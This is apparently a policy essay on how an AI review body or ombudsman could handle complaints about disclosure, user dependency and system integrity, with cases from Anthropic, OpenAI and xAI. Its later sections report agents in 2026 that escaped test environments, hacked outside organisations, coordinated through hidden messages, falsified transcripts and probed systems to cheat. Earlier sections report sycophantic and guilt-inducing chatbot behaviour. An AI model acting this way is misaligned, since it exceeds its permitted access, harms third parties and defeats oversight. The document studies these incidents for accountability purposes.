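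METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and read a private version of the risk report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

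METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

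The private version helps to explain why. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

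METR estimated that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not all agree. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress. The estimate is weak evidence that the August wording was wrong, because it is so uncertain and is for a later month. The private version of the report is much stronger evidence, because it records what Anthropic believed.

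An ombudsman with both versions might find that the public sentence was defensible but incomplete. Anthropic's best guess was below two, but readers did not learn how close it was to two, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

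The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the review, explains that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

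Less access can mean fewer redactions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the same document for METR. The reviewers worked only from its internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. One likely reason is that the reviewers had seen much less that a competitor would want.

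Criticism of this kind can still get a company to correct itself. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But all of this depended on Anthropic's consent, and a provider with more to hide could choose not to invite METR.

### The model name on the screen

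In September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, complained that a different model was answering some of their messages while the screen still showed GPT-4o's name. Campaigners, many of them posting under the hashtag #keep4o, said users had found another model's name in the technical data sent with the replies. They argued that people were paying for one product and getting another, and that merely personal or emotional messages could trigger the switch.

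OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. After the complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

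The two sides therefore agreed on much of what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI had given proper notice. OpenAI had posted a general announcement on a company website before the complaints, but a subscriber who had not read it would naturally assume that the model named on the screen was the one replying. Asking the chatbot is a poor check, because models often identify themselves incorrectly and the user cannot confirm the answer.

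OpenAI's best defence is that a more careful model may well serve someone in distress better, and that telling them the system had flagged their message might upset them further. That is a reason to word the notice gently, or perhaps to delay it, but it does not seem to justify leaving up a label that many users would misread, especially when the message was harmless. An ombudsman might uphold the complaint about the label and reject the one about the switching itself.

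To go further, the review body would need the routing logs, because campaigners could show examples of the switch but not how often it happened or how many of the messages were actually sensitive. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 prompted a different complaint, about users' attachment to the model.

### What a published record leaves out

Requiring organisations to publish a standard record of each system could spare people these disputes. Dutch cities already publish algorithm registers, which list the software they use to make or support decisions. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could learn from such a register.

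The researchers studied one entry in the register of a city they do not name. It described Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. Eight people took part: four from the city, two from municipal ombudsmen and two from civil society organisations. After interviews and a first workshop, six of them spent three hours adding to a map of the system and the bodies responsible for it. The researchers then used the maps to work out how things could go wrong.

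The register stated that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments had found. Participants from civil society could not tell whether the assessments still applied to the version in use. The fundamental rights assessment, which the city let the researchers read, also lacked detail. It mentioned legal tests without describing them, and it answered a question about errors by stating that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

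The researchers used this to build a scenario in which a citizen complains to the ombudsman, the city hands over the assessment, and the ombudsman cannot use it to scrutinise how the program applies the law. The study did not test this with a real complaint. A real Dutch municipal ombudsman could also ask for more than the assessment, since the city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations.

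The two ombudsman staff were sceptical for another reason. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen cared more about how a decision affected the citizen than about how the system worked. They contributed less to the maps than anyone else. The objection matters because a review body staffed by engineers might produce an excellent account of a provider's software and miss what had happened to the person who complained.

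Two ombudsman employees and one rule-based program provide little evidence about chatbots. But the difference between reporting that an assessment was done and reporting its findings would matter at least as much for a model that changes every few weeks. A provider's published record would help a review body more if it gave the results, date and model version for each test. De Troya and colleagues also suggest involving ombudsmen, journalists and other experts in designing registers, since these experts are more likely than most citizens to use the details.

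### True information that a provider keeps secret

Sometimes a provider has a good reason to withhold the truth. If it announced a gap in its filters against biological weapons before fixing it, it could help someone exploit the gap. If it kept the gap secret, it would fail the fourth question, because no outsider could check its safety claims, but publishing would be worse.

The obvious compromise is to let the provider inform the review body in confidence. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A review body with the right powers could ask to see the full text.

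METR has done something similar by agreement. It read drafts, with and without redactions, of Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might act on its own to undermine people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In March 2026, METR again saw the full text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and judged the redactions against four criteria. The public could not see the redacted text, but it had an outside opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable.

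Confidential disclosure of this sort could satisfy a duty to let someone check, but not a duty to inform users, who would know no more than before. Nor could it excuse a misleading public statement. Anthropic had a plausible reason to hide technical details that might help competitors go faster, but it could have written "roughly two" in its August report without revealing any of them, so secrecy does not explain the more reassuring phrase. A review body could test other reports the same way, by asking whether a reader of the public version would reach roughly the same conclusion as a reader of the private one.

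Security reasons for secrecy are also hard to separate from commercial ones. A method that would speed up a rival's research is worth money to its owner, and might be dangerous if everyone had it. The provider will tend to stress the danger. The body would have to decide for itself how much of the secrecy was necessary and for how long, since the reason for staying silent about a security gap is much weaker once the gap is closed.

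Some people would prefer to send the evidence to elected politicians instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Unlike METR, Congress could compel disclosure, but it would be less suited to reading version histories for individual complainants, and a committee may leak.

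Pressing providers too hard could discourage voluntary disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. If every candid report led to an investigation while silent companies escaped, providers would learn to publish less. A review body could reduce that risk by counting prompt, voluntary disclosure in a provider's favour and by using its powers first on companies that publish little.

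## User dependency as a matter for review

A provider could disclose everything about a chatbot and still leave some users unable to manage without it. Investigating this would be more delicate for a review body than checking release notes, because many of those users would say they were happy. The body would also need to define dependency clearly.

### Dependency, heavy use, attachment and addiction

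Dependency becomes visible when a person tries to cut down. A programmer who works with a chatbot for nine hours a day, then goes on holiday without it and feels fine, uses it heavily but is not dependent on it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes a night may be dependent if they cannot sleep without it.

Attachment is a feeling, such as affection or loyalty, and is much more common than dependency. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports an American Psychological Association figure that 49% of adults speak with AI as if it were a friend. Most of them would presumably be annoyed if the AI disappeared, but not much worse off.

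Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis. Researchers borrow six signs from other behavioural addictions: preoccupation, changes of mood, a need for increasing use, withdrawal symptoms, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, cites a Drexel University study that found all six in teenagers' online posts. But the teenagers were describing their own overreliance on chatbots built for companionship. Their posts show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether ChatGPT produces it.

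Dependency is not always bad. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin, and a disabled person might depend on a chatbot in much the same way. A review body therefore could not treat dependency as a fault in itself. It would have to examine what the provider had done to cause it and how the provider treated people once they were dependent.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o without warning. Many users complained on Reddit. Some had lost a way of working and others felt they had lost a friend, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the model back and admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on for their work.

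GPT-4o stayed available to paying users for another six months. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) recounts what happened next. By its account, Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, and said in October that OpenAI had no plans to retire the model. On 28 November the company told developers it would withdraw their access to one version on 16 February 2026, but a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Subscribers therefore had 15 days' notice, compared with more than eleven weeks for developers.

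OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. The campaigners object that most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and could not choose it. Even by the company's figure, about 800,000 people still used the model.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest. Lai collected 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, excluding advertisements and duplicates. The posts carried the hashtag #keep4o and dated from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all, developed ten labels and applied them with a high level of agreement.

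They found two kinds of reliance. About 13% of posts expressed *instrumental dependency*, which is reliance on the model as a tool by people who had learned its quirks and built their work around it. One person called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. About 27% of posts expressed *relational attachment*, a bond with the model as a companion. Some users had named their companion and believed that it could exist only in GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 6% of posts expressed both kinds, and well over half received none of the ten labels.

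This difference affects which remedies would help. Someone with a broken workflow mostly needs time and a comparable tool, but nobody can provide an equivalent replacement for Rui. Advance warning might still help, since one user grieved that they had no chance to say goodbye. Lai suggests that providers offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

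Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model was linked to protest about rights, using a program that searched the posts for words about each. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also used rights language, against 14.9% of the rest. Posts that mentioned lost choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and attachment. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used rights language, but that is only 16 posts.

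In the paper's abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst, which is stronger than the evidence allows. Elsewhere, Lai describes the results as associations and warns that people may exaggerate their feelings in public. Everyone in the sample had already joined the protest, and the average account contributed about four posts. Lai did not check whether anyone had trouble working or sleeping afterwards. The posts are good evidence that both kinds of reliance exist, but they don't show how many users were dependent.

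The #keep4o movement overstates the study's findings, citing it as proof that the removal caused "neurological" bereavement and that users who lost their choice were twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai did not measure brain activity or record who joined.

### Harm from dependency or a failure of accountability

On one view, the protest was a sign of harm. A user who wrote of GPT-4o "He's my everything" had come to rely on a commercial product that was inclined to please. OpenAI had to reverse an especially flattering update to it in April 2025. Altman has said that people's relationships with AI deserve more concern. Those who take this view would expect some distress whenever the model was withdrawn, and might see that distress as a reason to end the reliance sooner.

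The campaigners blame OpenAI. They argue that the company marketed GPT-4o as a companion, sold people subscriptions, promised them notice, and then called their bond with the model unhealthy when it wanted to retire it. They describe GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, particularly for neurodivergent people. In their survey of 604 users, 75% reported more real-world connections and only 1% said their social lives had got worse. Because the campaigners ran the survey themselves, the respondents may be unusually devoted to the model. The campaigners also claim that the benefits were comparable to those of antidepressants, but a survey cannot support that claim without a controlled trial.

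These views conflict less than they seem to. If the users were dependent, OpenAI had more reason to give them long notice and help with the change. A reviewer could uphold the complaint about notice without deciding whether anyone's attachment was healthy. OpenAI could reply that a longer notice period would have kept vulnerable people on a riskier model, but it would have to explain why it had kept selling access to that model for six months.

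### Trials and published rates

Protesters' accounts cannot show whether chatbots make people dependent or people who are already struggling rely on them more. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people to different products or amounts of use.

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Fang and colleagues gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

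In the revised paper, the researchers report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. But participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The Florida Attorney General relies on that correlation, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial therefore does not show how much effect heavy use had. It also had no group without a chatbot, and average use was only about five minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

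*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. They randomly assigned versions to 3,532 people in trials, some of which lasted a month. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. This is better evidence that a provider's design choices affect attachment. However, the lack of benefit does not establish harm, and a month may be too short for dependency to develop.

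Providers have also published rates from their own data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that, of about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, roughly one in 1,200 showed severe signs of attachment and roughly one in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency.

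The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI counted people in a week and Anthropic counted conversations. Each company also chose its own definition and used software to find the cases. A conversation may show that someone relies heavily on a chatbot, but it rarely shows what happens when they stop. The rates suggest that dependency affects a small proportion of users, which can still be a large number of people.

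### What the attorneys general allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and gave it simulated compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of fostering dangerous emotional dependencies. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's further allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. If true, this would be particularly serious, because a teenager with nobody else to talk to would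 find it harder to use ChatGPT less.

In Florida's earlier complaint, the attorney general attributes the dependence to a memory feature that was on by default, the chatbot's use of "I" and imitation of emotion, its tendency to avoid disagreement, and its suggestions for where a conversation might go next. The alleged motive is that longer conversations bring OpenAI more training data and paid subscriptions.

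The complaint's most detailed example is that of Allan Brooks. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher later examined the logs and found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed their delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General calls such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's ability to choose for themselves.

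OpenAI says it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. According to Levy, it also says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's concession that "no system can be perfect". Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases of this kind.

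The average is a weak answer, because a few teenagers could still be spending whole nights on the product. But the states' case has a gap too. Florida infers OpenAI's intentions largely from ChatGPT's behaviour, public statements and outside research, and several of the features have innocent uses. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and a suggested next step is often helpful. Internal records would help settle whether OpenAI designed these features to keep people talking. The states may obtain those records in the lawsuits, and a review body would want the same ones.

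### Australia's clause on emotional intimacy

In October 2026 Australia's House of Representatives added chatbots to an online safety bill, the Digital Duty of Care Bill. The change is much narrower than the ban on emotional intimacy with chatbots that news reports described. The text in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) covers only a chatbot that both fosters "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships" and simulates emotional intimacy. It does not cover adults, and Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children could still use chatbots.

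Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) does not mention the chatbot clause among the Act's provisions, so it is unclear whether the clause is in the final Act.

Most of the criticism was about the wider bill. The opposition objected that an earlier draft had weak safeguards for free speech and gave a minister too much power, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. American officials complained of vague requirements and rigid rules on how platforms must design their products.

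The chatbot clause has its own problems. An investigator would have to establish that a particular child depended on a chatbot in place of other people, and not because other people were already absent. "Simulates emotional intimacy" might also cover a homework helper with a warm manner, although most of these should be excluded because the clause also requires that the product foster dependence. The wording is still a useful starting point for a review body because it concerns what the product does to encourage dependence rather than the child's feelings.

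### What a reviewer could fault

A provider's design choices would be the most important thing to examine and the hardest to judge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that companion apps often responded to users' goodbyes by trying to make them feel guilty or pleading with them to stay, and that these tactics kept people chatting for longer. A reviewer could reasonably fault a provider for such tactics because they put pressure on someone who is trying to leave. Warmth alone is harder to fault, since many people want it and it may do them good. To criticise it, the reviewer should probably need evidence that the provider knew it was making people dependent and kept it for the revenue.

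Warnings are easier to check but may achieve little. OpenAI added one about overuse to ChatGPT in August 2025. A reviewer could ask whether the company tested it and whether people who saw it took more breaks. A provider that advertised its product as a devoted friend while warning users in small print not to get attached would deserve criticism for the contradiction.

The reviewer would also look at how the system responded to people in distress, perhaps by comparing the provider's policy with a sample of conversations and asking clinicians whether the replies were sensible. Intervening too much can be a fault, as can intervening too little. In the campaigners' survey, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said it had become harder or impossible to use because OpenAI switched sensitive messages to another model. The complaint deserves an answer even though the survey's sample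 is partisan.

Notice before a withdrawal would be the simplest matter to decide, because the evidence is mostly promises and dates. Platformer argues for at least several months, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. If the campaigners' timeline is right, a reviewer could well find that 15 days was not plenty of notice and recommend that subscribers get at least as long as developers. The campaigners also allege that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe, which the reviewer could check against the system prompt. If the allegation is true, the company used the companion itself to persuade attached users to accept the change, without telling them.

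### A contented user who asks to be left alone

Suppose a retired teacher talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening. He once gave it up for a week, barely slept and went back. He eats well, pays his bills and sees his daughter on Sundays. She complains to the review body that the chatbot has taken over his life. He writes to say that he is content and would like everyone to leave him alone.

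He is dependent by the definition used here, but the body should not investigate him. Adults are entitled to rely on things their children dislike, and the trials offer no good reason to think his evenings are harming him. Reading his conversations against his wishes would be a serious intrusion. If his messages showed he was planning suicide or had stopped eating, the provider should respond whether or not he was content, but his daughter alleges nothing like that.

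His contentment does not clear the provider, though. A chatbot that flattered its users and made them feel guilty about leaving might have many contented customers. The body could examine the product without his involvement, by using test accounts and asking for the provider's internal research on how people come to rely on it. It might find that the provider had deliberately made the chatbot hard to stop using.

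If the body recommended a less clingy chatbot and the provider complied overnight, he might lose his companion as abruptly as GPT-4o's users lost theirs in August 2025. The body could reduce that risk by recommending that the provider change the product for new customers first and give existing ones several months' notice and a choice about when to switch. Some of them would keep a design that the body had criticised, at least for a while, but that seems better than forcing the change on an adult who knows about the criticism and wants to carry on.

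## System integrity as a matter for review

The woman in Leeds complained that her chatbot had changed overnight, which is a complaint about system integrity. None of the proposals for an AI ombudsman covers such complaints, so the two tests here only illustrate how an investigator might judge one.

Under an *identity test*, the investigator would check whether the system in use, including its system prompt and surrounding software, was the one the provider described. Under a *limits test*, they would check whether the system had stayed within the provider's stated limits, such as a promise that it would never advise a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A system can pass one test and fail the other, for example if the advertised model exceeds a stated limit, or if someone has secretly substituted a different model that stays within them all.

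A provider that promises almost nothing can hardly fail the limits test. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every provider to state certain basic limits.

### Security, accuracy and alignment

Cybersecurity means keeping out people who should not have access. A hacker who rewrites a chatbot's system prompt causes both a security failure and an integrity failure. But a thief who copies customers' billing details does not change the chatbot, and an update that managers have approved can fail the identity test without a security breach.

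Accuracy concerns whether the answers are right. Providers commonly warn that their chatbots make mistakes, so a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong is inaccurate but is still the product they described. If a provider advertised a score on a medical test and then replaced the model with one that could not match it, the product would no longer fit its description.

Alignment concerns whether a system does what its developers, or people more generally, want. It overlaps most with integrity when training produces behaviour that the developer did not intend. An integrity investigation, by contrast, checks whether a system matches what its provider has said about it. A company could openly sell a companion app that pleads with users not to leave. The app would behave as the company intended and described, but many people would think it badly aligned.

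### Four kinds of cause

Users see only the symptom, and very different events can produce the same one.

| Cause | Example | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised change with unforeseen effects | An approved update makes a chatbot flatter people | A signed-off change shortly before the complaints began, and tests that missed the problem |
| Unauthorised change by an insider | An employee edits the system prompt without review | An edit from a staff account, with no approval |
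| Outside tampering | A hacker alters the prompt or the model | Signs of a break-in, or an edit that no employee can account for |
| Unintended behaviour from training | An agent learns to cheat at its tasks | No recent change, and the same behaviour in a stored copy of the model |

The categories can be hard to separate. If a hacker makes an edit using an employee's stolen password, it appears under that employee's account, so the investigator would need sign-in records as well as the edit history. None of the three cases below involved outsiders tampering with a model, as far as the companies have disclosed.

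### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

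OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked useful when staff tested them alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up, and people can favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

The standard pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

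An investigator could easily uphold a complaint under the identity test, because the product kept the name GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update and that it put too little in its release notes. The limits test is harder to apply. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, discourages flattery, but the company presents the document as a description of its aims. A fair finding would treat missing a published aim as a lesser fault than breaking a promise.

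Stored copies of the two versions would be the best evidence, because an investigator could put the same questions to both and see whether the change was real. The approval record would show that OpenAI had authorised the change. The testers' notes would help show how far its effects were unforeseen, since the company had some warning that the model's manner had changed. To find which training change did the damage, an investigator might have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. That would be expensive, and a complainant who wanted an apology and better release notes would not need it.

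### The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025

Grok is the chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built into the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects, including one about HBO's name changes.

According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial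 AI* treats the statement as confirming the leading theory, that someone had changed the prompt.

A review body would need to check xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorised". A company has an interest in using that word, because it puts the blame on one person. The edit history should show which account made the change and whether anyone approved it. Sign-in records should show whether the account's owner was using it, and staff messages might reveal whether a manager had asked for the change informally. No public evidence shows that a manager did, but xAI released too little information for outsiders to rule it out.

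Even if xAI's account is right, Grok failed the identity test, because users were getting a chatbot with instructions that its provider disowned. The company's controls were also at fault. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. After a second such edit in three months, a reviewer might recommend that no single person be able to change the prompt.

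A later failure, by contrast, probably came from an authorised instruction with unforeseen effects, though only the approval record could confirm this. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". Publishing the prompts makes such instructions easier for outsiders to spot, but it does not prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

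### The agents that left their test environments in 2026

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI's agents should have had no internet access and, in most of the tests, no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server in May, and that one of its teams noticed some of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI rebuilt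 the server in early July. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI attributes much of this to training. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common, and that training had reinforced them. The agents were also working on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

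Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of about 141,000 test runs, which found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

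On 9 September Anthropic (2026) revised that view and reported a fourth incident, from January. It concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic's researchers could make the better diagnosis because the transcripts had been stored. They restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the misconfiguration had been the whole explanation, those hints should have had more effect. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, became much less likely to continue when the researchers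 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The misconfiguration had therefore exposed somewhat different faults in the two models.

A separate incident also counts against blaming the test environment alone. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

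It is debatable whether these cases belong under system integrity, because some of the models were internal and unavailable to customers, and the limits they crossed were conditions of a test rather than promises to the public. But Hugging Face had as much reason to complain about a research model as about a product. A sensible remit would define a system as "in use" once it acts on outsiders' systems, and would include the test's boundaries among the stated limits.

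An investigator would first want the network settings, to see whether the way out was already open, as Anthropic reports, or whether the agents forced it open, as OpenAI reports. Training records and copies of the model saved at different stages would then show whether the behaviour grew during training. OpenAI has quarantined the main model's trained parameters, so it should be possible to test that model again. But a provider's first repair can destroy evidence, as happened in July, when rebuilding the server also cleared the agents' messages from it.

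The agents' own records also need careful handling. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts but did not see them alter the master copy. The inquiry drew almost entirely on data from 7 to 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A review body with the power to demand records could examine both.

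### The European Commission and the research exemption

Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyber offence. In September, the Commission also began looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

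In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both had already handed over material voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

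Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes these details to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

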